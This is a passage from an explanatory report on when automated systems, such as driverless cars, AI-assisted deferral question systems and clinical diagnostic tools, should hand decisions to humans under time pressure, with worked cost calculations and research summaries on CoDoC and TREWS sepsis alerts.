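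Rosbach and colleagues counted AI advice as harmful when an expert followed it from the correct side of a threshold to the wrong side. The threshold was 25 percent tumor cells, which direct DNA sequencing requires. This happened in 38 of 560 assisted estimates, or about 7 percent, 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. But the final estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it.

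Nineteen cases per condition are too few to tell whether haste makes such errors worse. Some of the switches may also have been ordinary inconsistency, because experts don't always give the same estimate when they look at the same image two weeks later. The experts followed the AI from the wrong side of the threshold to the correct side only 29 times, so its influence did more harm than good at the threshold, even though it made the average estimate more accurate.

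In their first report of the experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues add that participants had no clinical background on the patients and may have been less careful than they are at work.

Time pressure reduces accuracy more when a tool gives people material to read instead of an answer. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, participants answered clinical questions alone and then with a medical search engine. Searching raised the share of correct answers by 29 percentage points under low time pressure, to 65 percent, but by only 10 points under high time pressure, to 41 percent. An operator who receives a video clip and a map also needs time to use them, so sending more information won't help if the operator has only ten seconds to answer.

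### Where haste did not make things worse

A good automated aid can make up for much of the accuracy that people lose by hurrying. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether each pair was the same person. Participants then saw the answer of a simulated recognition system and could change their own. They knew the system was right 92.3 percent of the time. The published averages imply that first answers were right about 63 percent of the time after two seconds and 68 percent after ten. The gap was smaller for final answers, which were right 77.6 percent of the time after two seconds and 79.8 percent after ten.

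Hua and colleagues expected people with less time to accept more of the system's errors, but found no significant increase. When the system was wrong, participants' accuracy fell by 44 percent from first to final answer if they had viewed the faces for two seconds, and by 31 percent if they had viewed them for ten. The larger drop at two seconds fits the prediction, but the system made only two errors at each speed, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Participants also had unlimited time to answer once the faces had disappeared, unlike an operator with a car waiting.

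An aid has to be good to have this effect. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* found that people missed more targets under high time pressure and that a moderately reliable aid didn't make up for it.

Findings on whether time pressure makes people rely more on tools are mixed, although *Offloading Score* (2026), which proposes a way to measure people's dependence on AI, calls the evidence for an increase robust. Rosbach and colleagues cite an experiment by Rieger and Manzey in which people relied on the machine less when time was critical. Swaroop and colleagues describe work by Cao and others in which people with less time to reconsider their first answer usually stuck to it. Sticking to a first answer can protect people from bad advice, but it also makes them ignore good advice.

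In Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer, and they did not accept significantly more errors when the timer was on. But people who had worked against the timer kept up their pace after it disappeared, which made the two conditions harder to compare. Operators who get used to answering quickly may also rush questions that could have waited.

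### Measuring the answers that matter

A designer deciding whether to trust a particular operator with a particular question needs two figures that these percentages don't provide: how accurate people are on the cases the system refers to them, in the time it allows, and how accurate the system would have been on the same cases.

Operators' general accuracy is a poor guide to how well they will answer referred cases in a hurry. Suppose a system would be right on 70 percent of the cases it refers to its operators, who are right on 90 percent of ordinary cases in an unhurried test. The referred cases are unusually hard, so the operators might get only 75 percent of them right with plenty of time and 65 percent in ten seconds. Asking for a ten-second answer would then lower accuracy by 5 points, even if every answer came in time, instead of raising it by the 20 points the test implies.

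It also helps to separate the errors people correct from the errors they introduce. Let s be the share of referred cases on which the system's own answer is right. Let c be the share of its wrong answers that the person corrects, and d the share of its right answers that the person replaces with wrong ones. Then:

accuracy after asking = s(1 − d) + (1 − s)c

Asking improves accuracy only if (1 − s)c is greater than sd. In the face-matching experiment, the system's accuracy, s, was 92.3 percent, and people's final accuracy averaged 78.9 percent. People must therefore have rejected at least about 14.5 percent of the system's right answers, and more if they corrected any of its errors. Even a person who caught every error would have lowered accuracy by rejecting more than about one in twelve of the right answers.

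People can improve accuracy more when the system passes on only its doubtful cases. If the system were right in 60 percent of those cases, people who rejected the same 14.5 percent of right answers and corrected half of the wrong ones would raise accuracy to about 71 percent. People who are a poor check on all of a system's answers can therefore still be a good check on its doubtful cases.

To calculate these figures, the system has to record its own best answer before it asks an operator. Reviewers with plenty of time then have to work out the right answer from better evidence, such as footage from the Austin bus's cameras. Late answers need a separate count. People often take longest over the hardest cases, so leaving late answers out would make the operators look more accurate than they are.

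The test should also reproduce the source of the hurry. Rosbach and colleagues point out that in a clinic the pressure comes from the number of cases waiting, not from a countdown. A company could slip recorded cases with known answers into the operators' ordinary queue, including at busy times. It would need many such cases, because even if operators get 80 out of 100 right, their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 71 to 87 percent. Rare but dangerous questions, such as those about school buses, need their own sample.

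The system needs the same measurement to decide how much weight to give an answer. Suppose a car is 80 percent sure a bus's signals are on, and an operator says they are off. If operators are right 95 percent of the time, whether the signals are on or off, the probability that they are on falls to 17 percent. If hurried operators are right only 70 percent of the time, the probability falls only to 63 percent, and the car should stay where it is. Whether even 17 percent is low enough for the car to proceed depends on how much harm waiting another few seconds would do.

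## Deciding whether to ask: weighing the answer against the delay

A system should ask a person if it expects to lose more by acting on its own judgment than by waiting for the answer and acting on that. Let m be the probability that the machine's own choice would be wrong, and h the probability that its choice would still be wrong after the person has answered. Let E be the cost of an error, A the cost of asking (mainly the person's time and the interruption) and D the expected cost of delay. The machine should ask if

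mE > hE + A + D

Subtracting hE from both sides gives a more convenient form:

(m − h)E > A + D

The left side is the value of the answer and the right side is its price.

Without the delay, this is the usual rule in research on learning to defer. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) applies it to experts who charge a fee, so that asking is worthwhile if it reduces the expected loss by more than the fee. The paper adds that an inaccurate answer can still be worth buying. In its example, a weather model follows day-to-day changes well but always forecasts too high, and its forecasts are useful to a program that has learned to subtract the difference. So h should be the machine's error rate after it makes the best use of the answer, which may be lower than the expert's.

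### Why uncertainty alone is a poor reason to ask

Some early systems handed a decision to a person whenever the system was very uncertain. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) contrasts this with comparing the expected results of asking and of acting alone. In the rule above, the machine's uncertainty affects only m, so a machine can be very unsure and still have no reason to ask. Asking gains it nothing if the person is equally unsure, and very little if an error would hardly matter.

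A system also gains nothing by asking if it would do the same thing whatever the answer. For example, a self-driving car should stay stopped for a school bus even if a hurried operator says the bus's signals are off.

A machine that is almost certain may still have a good reason to ask. If it has a 1 percent chance of making an error that would cause a loss of 10,000, an answer from someone who never makes that error reduces the expected loss by 100.

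Sometimes the agent can look for the missing information itself. In an example from *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, a purchasing agent needs a specification that may or may not be in the records of earlier orders. Each failed search makes it less likely that the specification is there. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the records contain it, and that a search finds it half the time if they do. The first search has a 30 percent chance of success, the second 21 percent and the third 14 percent. At some point another search would take more time than it is likely to save, and the agent should ask.

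The same paper shows that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking earlier. If it has three hours of work that doesn't depend on the answer, and the answer takes two hours to arrive, it can ask before starting that work and lose no time.

### When every second costs the same

Suppose the machine errs 20 percent of the time and the person 5 percent. An error does 100 units of harm, each second of waiting does 2, and asking does none. The person's answer prevents an expected (0.20 − 0.05) × 100 = 15 units of harm, so asking is worthwhile only if the expected wait is under 7.5 seconds. If the question also takes up operator time worth 3 units, the limit falls to 6 seconds.

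Pressing operators to answer faster can backfire. If each second of delay counts as 2 units of harm and each error as 100, cutting the average wait from six seconds to four prevents 4 units of harm per question. But if the operators' error rate rises from 5 to 12 percent, the additional errors add an average of 7 units per question.

The machine should also reconsider while it waits. Suppose an operator answers in two seconds nine times out of ten and in twenty seconds otherwise. She averages 3.8 seconds, which is short enough that the machine should ask her. But if she hasn't answered after two seconds, she will take another 18. The machine would lose 36 by waiting for an answer worth 15, so it should stop waiting and act.

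| Plan | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 20 |
| Ask and wait as long as it takes | 12.6 |
| Ask, but act alone if no answer comes within two seconds | 10.5 |

Scerri and colleagues criticize systems that ask a person and then just wait. The researchers assume that nobody can guarantee when the person will answer, how good the answer will be, or whether the person has even seen the question. Their software assistants rescheduled meetings and ran other errands for a research group. A first version, which committed rigidly to either asking or acting alone, failed "dramatically". The later version planned a sequence of steps, so an assistant could hand over a decision, postpone the meeting to allow more time for an answer, and take the decision back if its user didn't respond.

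### When the answer has to arrive in time

Now suppose that waiting is free until a deadline. If no answer has come by then, the machine has to use a fallback that costs 60, such as an emergency stop in a traffic lane. The error rates are the same as before. Let q be the probability that the answer comes in time. Asking then has an expected cost of 5q + 60(1 − q), while acting alone costs 20, so asking is better only if

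q > (60 − 20) / (60 − 5) ≈ 0.73

Many drivers would not meet this standard. An estimated 71 percent of the older drivers who were reading when a takeover request came would have responded within five seconds, and 92 percent within seven. By this standard, a car should ask such a driver if it can give her seven seconds, but rely on its own judgment if it can give her only five.

The required probability depends heavily on the fallback.

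| Cost of the fallback | Chance of a timely answer needed for asking to beat acting alone |
|---|---|
| 20 (the machine uses its own judgment) | any chance at all |
| 30 | 40% |
| 60 | 73% |
| 100 | 84% |
| 300 | 95% |

If the machine may use its own judgment at the deadline, and waiting does no other harm, asking is never the worse choice. A timely answer lowers the expected loss from 20 to 5, and without one the machine is no worse off than if it had never asked. This holds only if the machine can still act as well at the deadline as it could before. A car that could have changed lanes gently six seconds ago may now only be able to brake hard.

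Whether asking is safe therefore depends on the fallback, so the same operator, answering the same question just as quickly, can make one system safer and another more dangerous. Stopping in front of an ambulance does serious harm, but the same stop in an empty parking lot would do almost none. A fallback with a harm below 20 is better than acting alone even if nobody ever answers, so a car in the parking lot should stop rather than guess.

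### Delays that are harder to price

*Time-Critical Action* (Horvitz and Seiver, 2013) calls these two patterns of harm "urgency" and "deadline", and adds a third, the "uncertain deadline", which falls at a time nobody knows in advance. If an operator always takes six seconds to answer, and the deadline is equally likely to be four or twelve seconds away, the answer has a 50 percent chance of arriving in time.

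Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft, and Seiver, a surgeon at Stanford, define the cost of delay as the value of the best action now minus the value of the best action later. To make this more realistic, they specify what the system does in the meantime, because a bleeding patient who is receiving fluids may lose less from a late decision than one who isn't. They also allow for the possibility that people will choose wrongly after the delay. They worked with trauma surgeons to estimate how much patients with different conditions lose as the journey to a trauma center takes longer.

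Delay can also change which action is right. *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (2013) explains that when an action loses value with time, a later action needs a higher probability of danger to justify it. Suppose an emergency stop saves 90 if the danger is real and loses 10 if it isn't. Stopping is worthwhile if the probability of danger is above 10 percent. If the stop would save only 30 by the time an operator approves it, the probability has to be above 25 percent. An operator who judges a request by the conditions when the machine sent it may therefore approve an action that is no longer worth taking.

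### When other questions are already waiting

Every question sent to a busy team also delays the questions behind it. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm work out when a language model should hand a question to experts who already have a backlog. They had the model write 20 answers to each question and propose the most common one, and they used the share of answers that agreed with it as the model's confidence. The system then either gave that answer to the user or sent the question to the experts' queue.

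In the main experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for an expert's review, and 0.03 per round for each question in the queue. One new question arrives each round. The experts can finish a question in 35 percent of rounds, and the queue holds at most eight questions.

The system should defer if the expected cost of an error exceeds the marginal cost of deferral. That marginal cost is the price of the review plus the expected rise in all future costs from making the queue one question longer. If a is the model's accuracy at a given level of confidence, b the number of questions already waiting and M(b) the marginal cost, the system should defer if

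1 − a > M(b)

M(b) never falls as the backlog grows, so the system should ask less readily. In the last round, when no more questions can arrive, the paper's formulas give M(b) = 0.25 + (0.03 / 0.35)(b + 0.65).

| Questions already waiting | Defer if the model's accuracy is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 69% |
| 2 | 52% |
| 4 | 35% |
| 6 | 18% |
| 8 | never (the queue is full) |

A model that is right half the time should therefore hand a question to an expert if two others are waiting, but answer it alone if four are. In earlier rounds the thresholds are the same or lower, because another question in the queue can also delay questions that haven't arrived yet. A company could shorten the queue by hiring more experts, but the rule treats the number of experts as fixed.

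Most systems that learn to defer estimate the model's accuracy from past cases before deployment. This one has to learn during use, and it gets feedback on an answer only if it sends the question to an expert. If the model's first few reviewed answers happen to be right, a system that relies on the average so far may stop deferring such questions, and then it never receives the reviews that would correct its overestimate of the model's accuracy.

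Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a pessimistic estimate, the lowest accuracy still reasonably compatible with the reviews. In a run of 100,000 questions, their formula gives an estimate of only 34 percent when 18 out of 20 answers were right, and 75 percent when 180 out of 200 were. The system therefore keeps asking about answers for which it has little evidence, though less readily when the queue is long.

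They tested the method on mathematics problems and medical exam questions. The next table shows the results on 100,000 medical questions for the larger of their two main models, both of which are small. Each figure is the additional penalty compared with a system that knows the model's accuracy from the start, where a wrong answer counts as one unit.

| Method | Additional cost |
|---|---|
| Pessimistic estimate, takes the queue into account | 100 |
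| Average so far, takes the queue into account | 2,237 |
| Agreement score taken as the accuracy, takes the queue into account | 2,579 |
| Learns the accuracy but ignores the queue | 7,611 |

On one set of mathematics problems, trusting the score without checking it had a cost of 232, compared with 424 for the pessimistic method. The score was a reasonable guide to accuracy there, so some of the expert checking was wasted. A less cautious version of the method did better than both, with a cost of 108. In a separate test in which the experts answered at once, taking the queue into account made almost no difference.

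This model assumes that experts are always right, which is doubtful under time pressure. If they were wrong 5 percent of the time, each deferral would save 0.05 less, and every threshold in the first table would drop by 5 points. If they hurried more as the queue grew, the thresholds would fall further when the backlog was longest, and the experts' wrong reviews would distort the system's estimate of the model's accuracy. The model also has no deadlines, since every waiting question adds the same penalty in every round.

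### What late help teaches

A machine that learns from people's help learns less when the help is late. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) studies supervisors who watch a robot and take control when it makes a mistake. If a supervisor takes over just before the robot hits a tree, the robot learns to avoid the tree but may not learn to stay on the path. If it doesn't, it will drift off again and the supervisor will have to take over again.

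Zhu and colleagues measured the effect by training a simulated humanoid robot on equal amounts of data from interventions with short, average or long delays. The robot's runs failed about three times as often after training with long delays as after training with short ones. A program acted as the supervisor in this test because the humanoid is too hard for people to control.

In driving simulations by Zhu and colleagues, human supervisors sometimes reacted too late to prevent a crash, or waited to see whether the car would recover by itself. After each intervention, the researchers asked them to rate how late it had been on a four-point scale, from a minor slip to a crash they could no longer prevent. The training program then compared stretches of driving. A stretch that made a slow supervisor step in was probably worse than one that gave an equally or more alert supervisor no reason to.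 The car learned to avoid whatever tended to come before an intervention, including mistakes that nobody had corrected at the time.

On a simulated highway, cars trained this way crashed or left the road in 34 percent of runs, compared with 85 percent for a standard method that ignores the delay. At an intersection, the difference was much smaller, 40 percent compared with 45. The highway figure rose to 58 percent with rougher supervisor ratings of how late each intervention was.

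These supervisors stepped in without being asked, so the experiments don't directly cover machines that ask for help. But the results suggest that a late answer does harm beyond the incident, because the machine will need help again with a mistake it could have learned to avoid. An operator needs only a few seconds after an incident to rate how late she was, so companies could easily collect these ratings.

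### When the numbers are wrong

The cost of delay is usually a guess. In the example with steady harm, halving the cost per second doubles the longest acceptable wait, from 7.5 to 15 seconds. But a bad guess doesn't always matter much. In a test on synthetic data, Saketos and colleagues raised the cost of keeping a question waiting tenfold, from 0.005 to 0.05 per round, and the share of questions deferred fell only from 50 to 45 percent. Another tenfold increase cut it to 23 percent. A designer can try a range of plausible costs, and needs a better estimate only if the decision changes within that range.

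It also matters whose losses from a delay the designer counts. Scerri and colleagues fault earlier methods for ignoring how a delay affects the rest of a team. When a driverless car blocks a street, much of the harm falls on people who never ordered a ride. A company that counted only its passengers' time would let its cars stop and wait too often.

A machine can also misjudge its own accuracy. Suppose it errs 20 percent of the time but estimates its error rate at 6 percent. With the earlier costs, a person's answer then seems to be worth 1 instead of 15, so the machine asks only if it expects a reply within half a second. On the medical questions, agreement among the 20 answers was almost useless for estimating either main model's accuracy unless all 20 agreed, and even then the larger model was right only 79 percent of the time. The pessimistic method coped well because it relied on the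 experts' reviews of past answers.

Rare disasters make the time limit harder to set, because they can account for most of the average cost of an error without appearing in the data. Suppose one error in a thousand costs a million instead of 100. The average error then costs about 1,100. If people prevent disasters as reliably as they prevent other errors, the machine should wait up to 82 seconds instead of 7.5. But there is a 74 percent chance that a designer's records of 300 errors include no disasters, in which case the designer would set the limit at 7.5 seconds.

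One safeguard is to exempt some decisions from the calculation. Users of the assistants that Scerri and colleagues built sometimes wanted to be sure that a particular decision came to them, so the researchers added constraints that guarantee it regardless of the expected consequences. These constraints protect users from a bad estimate but don't ensure that users answer in time.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

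A car can't make up for a fatal crash by driving well afterward. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) therefore calculate the probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout, multiplying the chances of avoiding it at each decision instead of adding up losses. A machine that is 99.9 percent safe at each decision has only a 37 percent chance of getting through a thousand decisions without a catastrophe.

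The machine can't learn by trial and error, because a single error could be catastrophic. It learns only from a mentor, who shows what she would do in the current situation. The aim is for the machine to become almost as safe as the mentor over the whole series of decisions, while asking about a shrinking share of them.

Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case, a machine that asks its mentor about a share of its decisions that shrinks toward zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. This holds even when an action that is safe in one situation is probably also safe in a similar one. But the machine can ask this rarely and still avoid catastrophe if the mentor's way of deciding belongs to a known family of rules that is simple enough to learn. The machine then mostly follows what it has learned, and asks when the situation is too different from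 every case in which the mentor chose the action it is about to take.

This approach doesn't need an estimate of what an error would cost, so a disaster missing from the records can't distort it. But the machine may ask a great many questions. For T decisions in situations described by n features, the proven upper limit on questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, that is about 100,000 questions in a million decisions with one feature, and about 720,000 with ten. The machine might ask far fewer.

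*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to machines that also have to do useful work. The researchers acknowledge that their method needs a perfect way of recognizing unfamiliar situations, which nobody has, and that it isn't ready for practical use.

Both papers assume that the mentor always answers, and that the machine asks, receives the answer and acts on it within a single step, so nothing in the world changes in between. Yet both give the example of a human driver who can take over from a robotic vehicle, and drivers need seconds to do that. The guarantee fits a program that is about to delete an archive and can safely pause, but it doesn't cover a car heading for a collision.

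If waiting is dangerous, the comparison must include w, the probability of getting through the wait unharmed. Asking is safer only if w multiplied by the probability that the mentor's action is safe is greater than the probability that the machine's own action is safe. If the machine's action is 99 percent safe and the mentor's is 99.9 percent safe, w has to be above 99.1 percent. A 1 percent chance of disaster during the wait is then enough to make asking more dangerous.

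## What clinical systems that hand cases to doctors show

A machine deciding whether to ask a person needs to estimate how likely each of them is to get the case wrong. A method called learning to defer makes these estimates from past cases. Medicine suits this method because hospital records often contain a scan, a doctor's opinion of it and the result of a later biopsy. But the best-known tests involve screening, where a day's delay rarely matters. For urgent care, the closest evidence comes from alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because hospitals have recorded how long clinicians take to respond to them.

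### How a system learns when to defer

Before researchers developed "learning to defer" methods, they mostly trained programs to hand off a case whenever the program's confidence was too low, no matter who would receive it. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proved in *Predict Responsibly* that this is equivalent to assuming the person is equally reliable on every case.

They give the example of a program that looks for melanoma and does badly on melanomas without pigment. A confidence threshold sends those cases to a doctor, who may do even worse. If the program is right 70 percent of the time on such cases and the doctor 60 percent, each handover lowers the chance of a correct diagnosis by 10 percentage points. The threshold can also keep a case from a doctor who would do better, as when the program is 90 percent sure but the doctor would be right 98 percent of the time.

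To avoid both errors, the training data must include the case, the truth and the doctor's answer. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, charge the system for the errors of whoever decides:

loss = (1 − r) × [machine wrong] + r × ([doctor wrong] + c)

Here r is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it doesn't, each bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise, and c is an optional penalty for deferring. If c is zero, the best policy is to defer whenever the doctor is at least as likely as the machine to be right about that case.

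Minimizing this loss directly is too hard for a computer, so Mozannar and Sontag train on a smoother substitute. They treat "defer" as one more possible answer, next to the diagnoses, and the program divides a total score of 1 among all of them:

training loss = −log(score of the true diagnosis) − [doctor right] × log(score of "defer")

Every case raises the score of the true diagnosis, and every case the doctor got right also raises the score of "defer". If the doctor's chance of being right is q, then with enough data and a flexible enough program, "defer" gets a score of q/(1 + q) and a diagnosis with probability p gets p/(1 + q).

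Suppose a scan has a 70 percent chance of showing cancer, and the doctor reads 80 percent of such scans correctly. The system scores cancer at 0.39, no cancer at 0.17 and deferring at 0.44, so it defers to the doctor. If the doctor reads only 60 percent correctly, cancer scores 0.44 and deferring 0.38, so the system labels the scan as cancer without deferring.

A simpler method is to train one program to diagnose and another to predict when the doctor is right, then compare their confidence. This also works with unlimited data, but it needlessly trains the diagnostic program on cases that the doctor will end up handling. Training the two together lets the diagnostic program specialize in the remaining cases. Mozannar and Sontag's method reached 70.1 percent accuracy from 2,000 training pictures in an experiment with everyday pictures and a simulated expert, compared with 62.3 percent for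 the simpler method. With the full set of 50,000 pictures, the advantage averaged only about one percentage point.

Doctors' answers are expensive to collect. In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) ask at most one expert about each training case, even when several are available. Their method matched the accuracy of the standard one with fewer than 40 percent of the queries.

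The early experiments used simulated experts. Madras and colleagues trained separate programs to stand in for the human decision-makers and gave them information that the deferring program lacked. In one test, they reversed about 30 percent of a simulated decision-maker's predictions for one group of people, which made it less accurate overall than the deferring program. The best combination of the two still outperformed either alone, because the deferring program mostly deferred on the group for which the decision-maker was reliable.

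### CoDoC

Hospitals often can't retrain the AI they buy, because regulators or the manufacturer require it to stay unchanged. In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) therefore didn't modify the diagnostic AI and instead trained a small additional program, CoDoC, to choose between the AI's answer and a clinician's.

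For each past case, CoDoC needs the AI's score, from 0 (certainly no disease) to 1 (certainly disease), the clinician's opinion, and the true diagnosis. It does not use the image. Dvijotham and Cemgil say in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (2023) that a few hundred cases are typically enough.

CoDoC then calculates what deferring would gain and lose at each score. Suppose the AI gives some mammograms a score of about 0.3 and would call them healthy. Out of every 1,000 women with cancer, a radiologist would catch 25 who have this score, and out of every 1,000 healthy women, she would wrongly recall 6 who have it. Deferring at this score raises sensitivity, the share of cancers found, by 2.5 points and lowers specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, by 0.6 points. If the hospital weights sensitivity and specificity equally, CoDoC defers. At a score near zero,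 she might catch 1 more cancer and wrongly recall 20 healthy women, so CoDoC accepts the AI's answer. The clinician typically gets the cases with middling scores.

With few past cases, many cutoffs fit the records equally well. CoDoC smooths the data so that a handful of unusual patients can't determine the cutoffs. This helped on the smallest dataset but made almost no difference on the large ones.

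The British test used mammograms of 25,856 women from two screening centers in England. Of these women, 414 had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. In Britain two people read each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. The American test used 7,074 exams from NYU Langone Health, where one radiologist had originally read each exam.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
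| **England** | | |
| Two readers, with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| **New York** | | |
| One radiologist | 96.7% | 84.5% |
| AI alone | 86.7% | 70.0% |
| CoDoC | 96.7% | 90.9% |

In England, CoDoC would also have cut human readings per case from 2.1 to 0.7. Dvijotham and Cemgil say it reduced false positives by 25 percent, although the specificities in the table imply a reduction of about 20 percent.

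In the New York test, the AI was much worse than the radiologist, yet using it for some of the cases improved specificity by more than six points. But the test included only about 30 cancers, so the sensitivity figures could easily have been different. Those figures also look better than the English ones partly because researchers counted only cancers confirmed within 120 days, and a cancer that everyone missed would often have been found later than that.

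Dvijotham and colleagues studied five commercial AI systems that used chest X-rays to decide who needed a laboratory test for tuberculosis. The X-rays came from 23,954 people in Dhaka, Bangladesh. All five systems did better than the radiologists, but deferring some cases to a radiologist improved the specificity of three of them by 1.7 to 5.0 points.

The two most accurate systems showed no significant gain. To check whether a better deferral rule could have helped, the researchers trained CoDoC on the same cases they tested it on and let it defer in up to ten separate ranges of scores. Even with these advantages, the results barely improved. A hospital can run the same check on its own records to see whether deferral could help before committing doctors' time to it.

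### What old records leave out

CoDoC's results come entirely from past cases. The radiologists read their scans without knowing that a program might choose between their answer and an AI's. If they received only the doubtful scans, they would see a different mix of cases and might become more cautious or more tired. These scans would also probably take longer to read than average, so cutting the number of readings by two-thirds may reduce the work by less than that.

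Dvijotham and colleagues counted readings per case but not how long each patient waited. That is reasonable for breast screening, which women in England have every three years. For a stroke, it would leave out delay, which is one of the main drawbacks of asking a doctor.

Some of CoDoC's results are still encouraging for emergency departments, where the doctor on duty keeps changing. In the English data, CoDoC improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every individual reader not included in its training data. It also deferred more often for women over 70, for whom the AI raised too many false alarms, although it was not given their ages.

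### How quickly clinicians answer sepsis alerts

Deployed sepsis systems provide the timing data that CoDoC lacks. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, or TREWS, monitors hospital patients and alerts clinicians when one may have sepsis. A clinician then looks at the patient and records whether she agrees. TREWS shows how long clinicians take to respond to its alerts, though it isn't an example of learning to defer, because it doesn't choose between its own decision and the clinician's.

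*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports on two years of data from five hospitals, in which TREWS produced 31,591 alerts. Clinicians entered an evaluation within one hour for 53 percent of them and within three hours for 73 percent. For 11 percent, or about 3,500 alerts, they never entered one. A system therefore can't depend on getting a recorded answer within the hour. The figures don't show exactly when treatment began, because some clinicians may have treated the patient first and filled in the form later.

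Clinicians agreed with 38 percent of the alerts they evaluated. A nurse or doctor who knows that most alerts are wrong has a reason to finish other work before responding.

### Did faster answers save lives?

Roy Adams and colleagues analyzed 6,877 patients with sepsis who had a TREWS alert before they received antibiotics (summarized by Medical Xpress, 2022). After adjustment for how ill the patients were, those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours were less likely to die in the hospital than the rest. Among patients the system also flagged as high risk, mortality was 4.5 percentage points lower in the promptly confirmed group.

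This does not prove that prompt confirmation saved them, because nobody assigned patients at random to a fast or slow response. Suppose that 1,000 patients have obvious sepsis and a 10 percent risk of death, and another 1,000 have confusing symptoms and a 20 percent risk. Clinicians confirm 80 percent of the obvious cases within three hours but only 40 percent of the confusing ones. Even if speed made no difference, 13.3 percent of the promptly confirmed patients would die, compared with 17.5 percent of the others.

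Researchers can adjust only for patient differences that appear in the records. Clinicians may hurry most to the patients who look closest to death, which would bias the results in the opposite direction and could hide a real benefit of speed.

Critics of the study pointed to blood tests for lactate, which doctors often order when they already suspect sepsis. Patients who had this test early did better, so early suspicion could explain both prompt confirmation and better outcomes. Adams's team replied that the critics had made unrealistic assumptions about how clinicians behave, and that further adjustment did not substantially change the main result. The adjustment makes the objection less worrying but can't rule out every other difference between the groups.

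The TREWS study was prospective, meaning the researchers followed patients as events happened. But every patient in the main comparison had an alert, so the study can't show what would have happened without TREWS. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary on medical AI, nevertheless describes the research as a trial that "showed reduced sepsis mortality".

A randomized trial in Thailand gives stronger evidence that alerts speed up treatment. According to *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, 68 percent of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arriving at the emergency department, compared with about 60 percent under standard care. By three hours, the gap had narrowed to about 5.5 percentage points. Almost a third of patients in the alert group still waited more than an hour,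 and these figures measure the speed of treatment, not whether fewer patients died.

Only three of the review's 11 studies measured what happened when hospitals used an alert. In the others, researchers built programs and tested their predictions. So there is now some evidence from working hospitals, but it concerns systems that alert doctors, not systems that decide some cases alone and defer the rest.

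### Alerts that come too late

A doctor's prompt response helps less if the system flags the patient too late. The commentary describes a widely used sepsis program from Epic, a maker of medical records software, that reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87 percent of cases. When researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, the figure fell to 63 percent. It fell to 53 percent when they used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The program had partly learned to recognize patients whom doctors were already worried about. At one large health system, staff acknowledged only 13 percent of the program's alerts in 2023.

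The definition of sepsis can cause a delay too. Developers often train programs to predict when a patient will meet the formal criteria, known as Sepsis-3. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and chose when to start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met the criteria. They may have suspected sepsis sooner on paper than they would on a busy ward, but the gap is large. An alert that accurately marks when a patient meets the criteria could still come hours after doctors would have wanted to start treatment.

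Alerting doctors earlier produces more false alarms, because early signs are ambiguous. After feedback from clinicians, the developers of TREWS changed the version at one hospital to send an alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction. This probably spares staff some unnecessary interruptions, but it also leaves less time for treatment.

### Changing the order of the reading queue

An AI can also leave every diagnosis to a doctor and only change the order in which she reads the scans. If it suspects a stroke or bleeding in the brain, it moves that scan to the front. This can save time, but how much depends heavily on how many scans are waiting.

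Suppose ten head scans are waiting, one of them shows a bleed, and a radiologist takes six minutes to read each one. The scan with the bleed is equally likely to be anywhere in the queue.

| How the radiologist orders the scans | Average wait before she opens the scan with the bleed |
|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 27 minutes |
| Flagged scans first; AI flags the bleed and two healthy scans | 6 minutes |
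| Flagged scans first; AI misses the bleed and flags two healthy scans | 33 minutes |

If the AI catches 90 percent of bleeds, the average wait falls from 27 minutes to about 9. But the patients whose bleeds it misses wait six minutes longer than they would have without it, which an average for all patients would not show.

When only two scans are in the queue and radiologists read them in order of arrival, the average wait is three minutes, so even a perfect AI could save no more than that. A trial in a quiet department could therefore find no benefit from an AI that would help a busy one. The same could happen if staff already mark urgent scans by hand, or if patients wait an hour for a surgeon after the scan is read. A useful trial would record the length of the queue and when treatment began, as well as when the radiologist opened the scan.

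Adams and colleagues suggest that future sepsis alert systems might reduce the burden on staff by prioritizing alerts for certain patients, since the difference in mortality was larger in the high-risk group.

### Doctors whose accuracy changes

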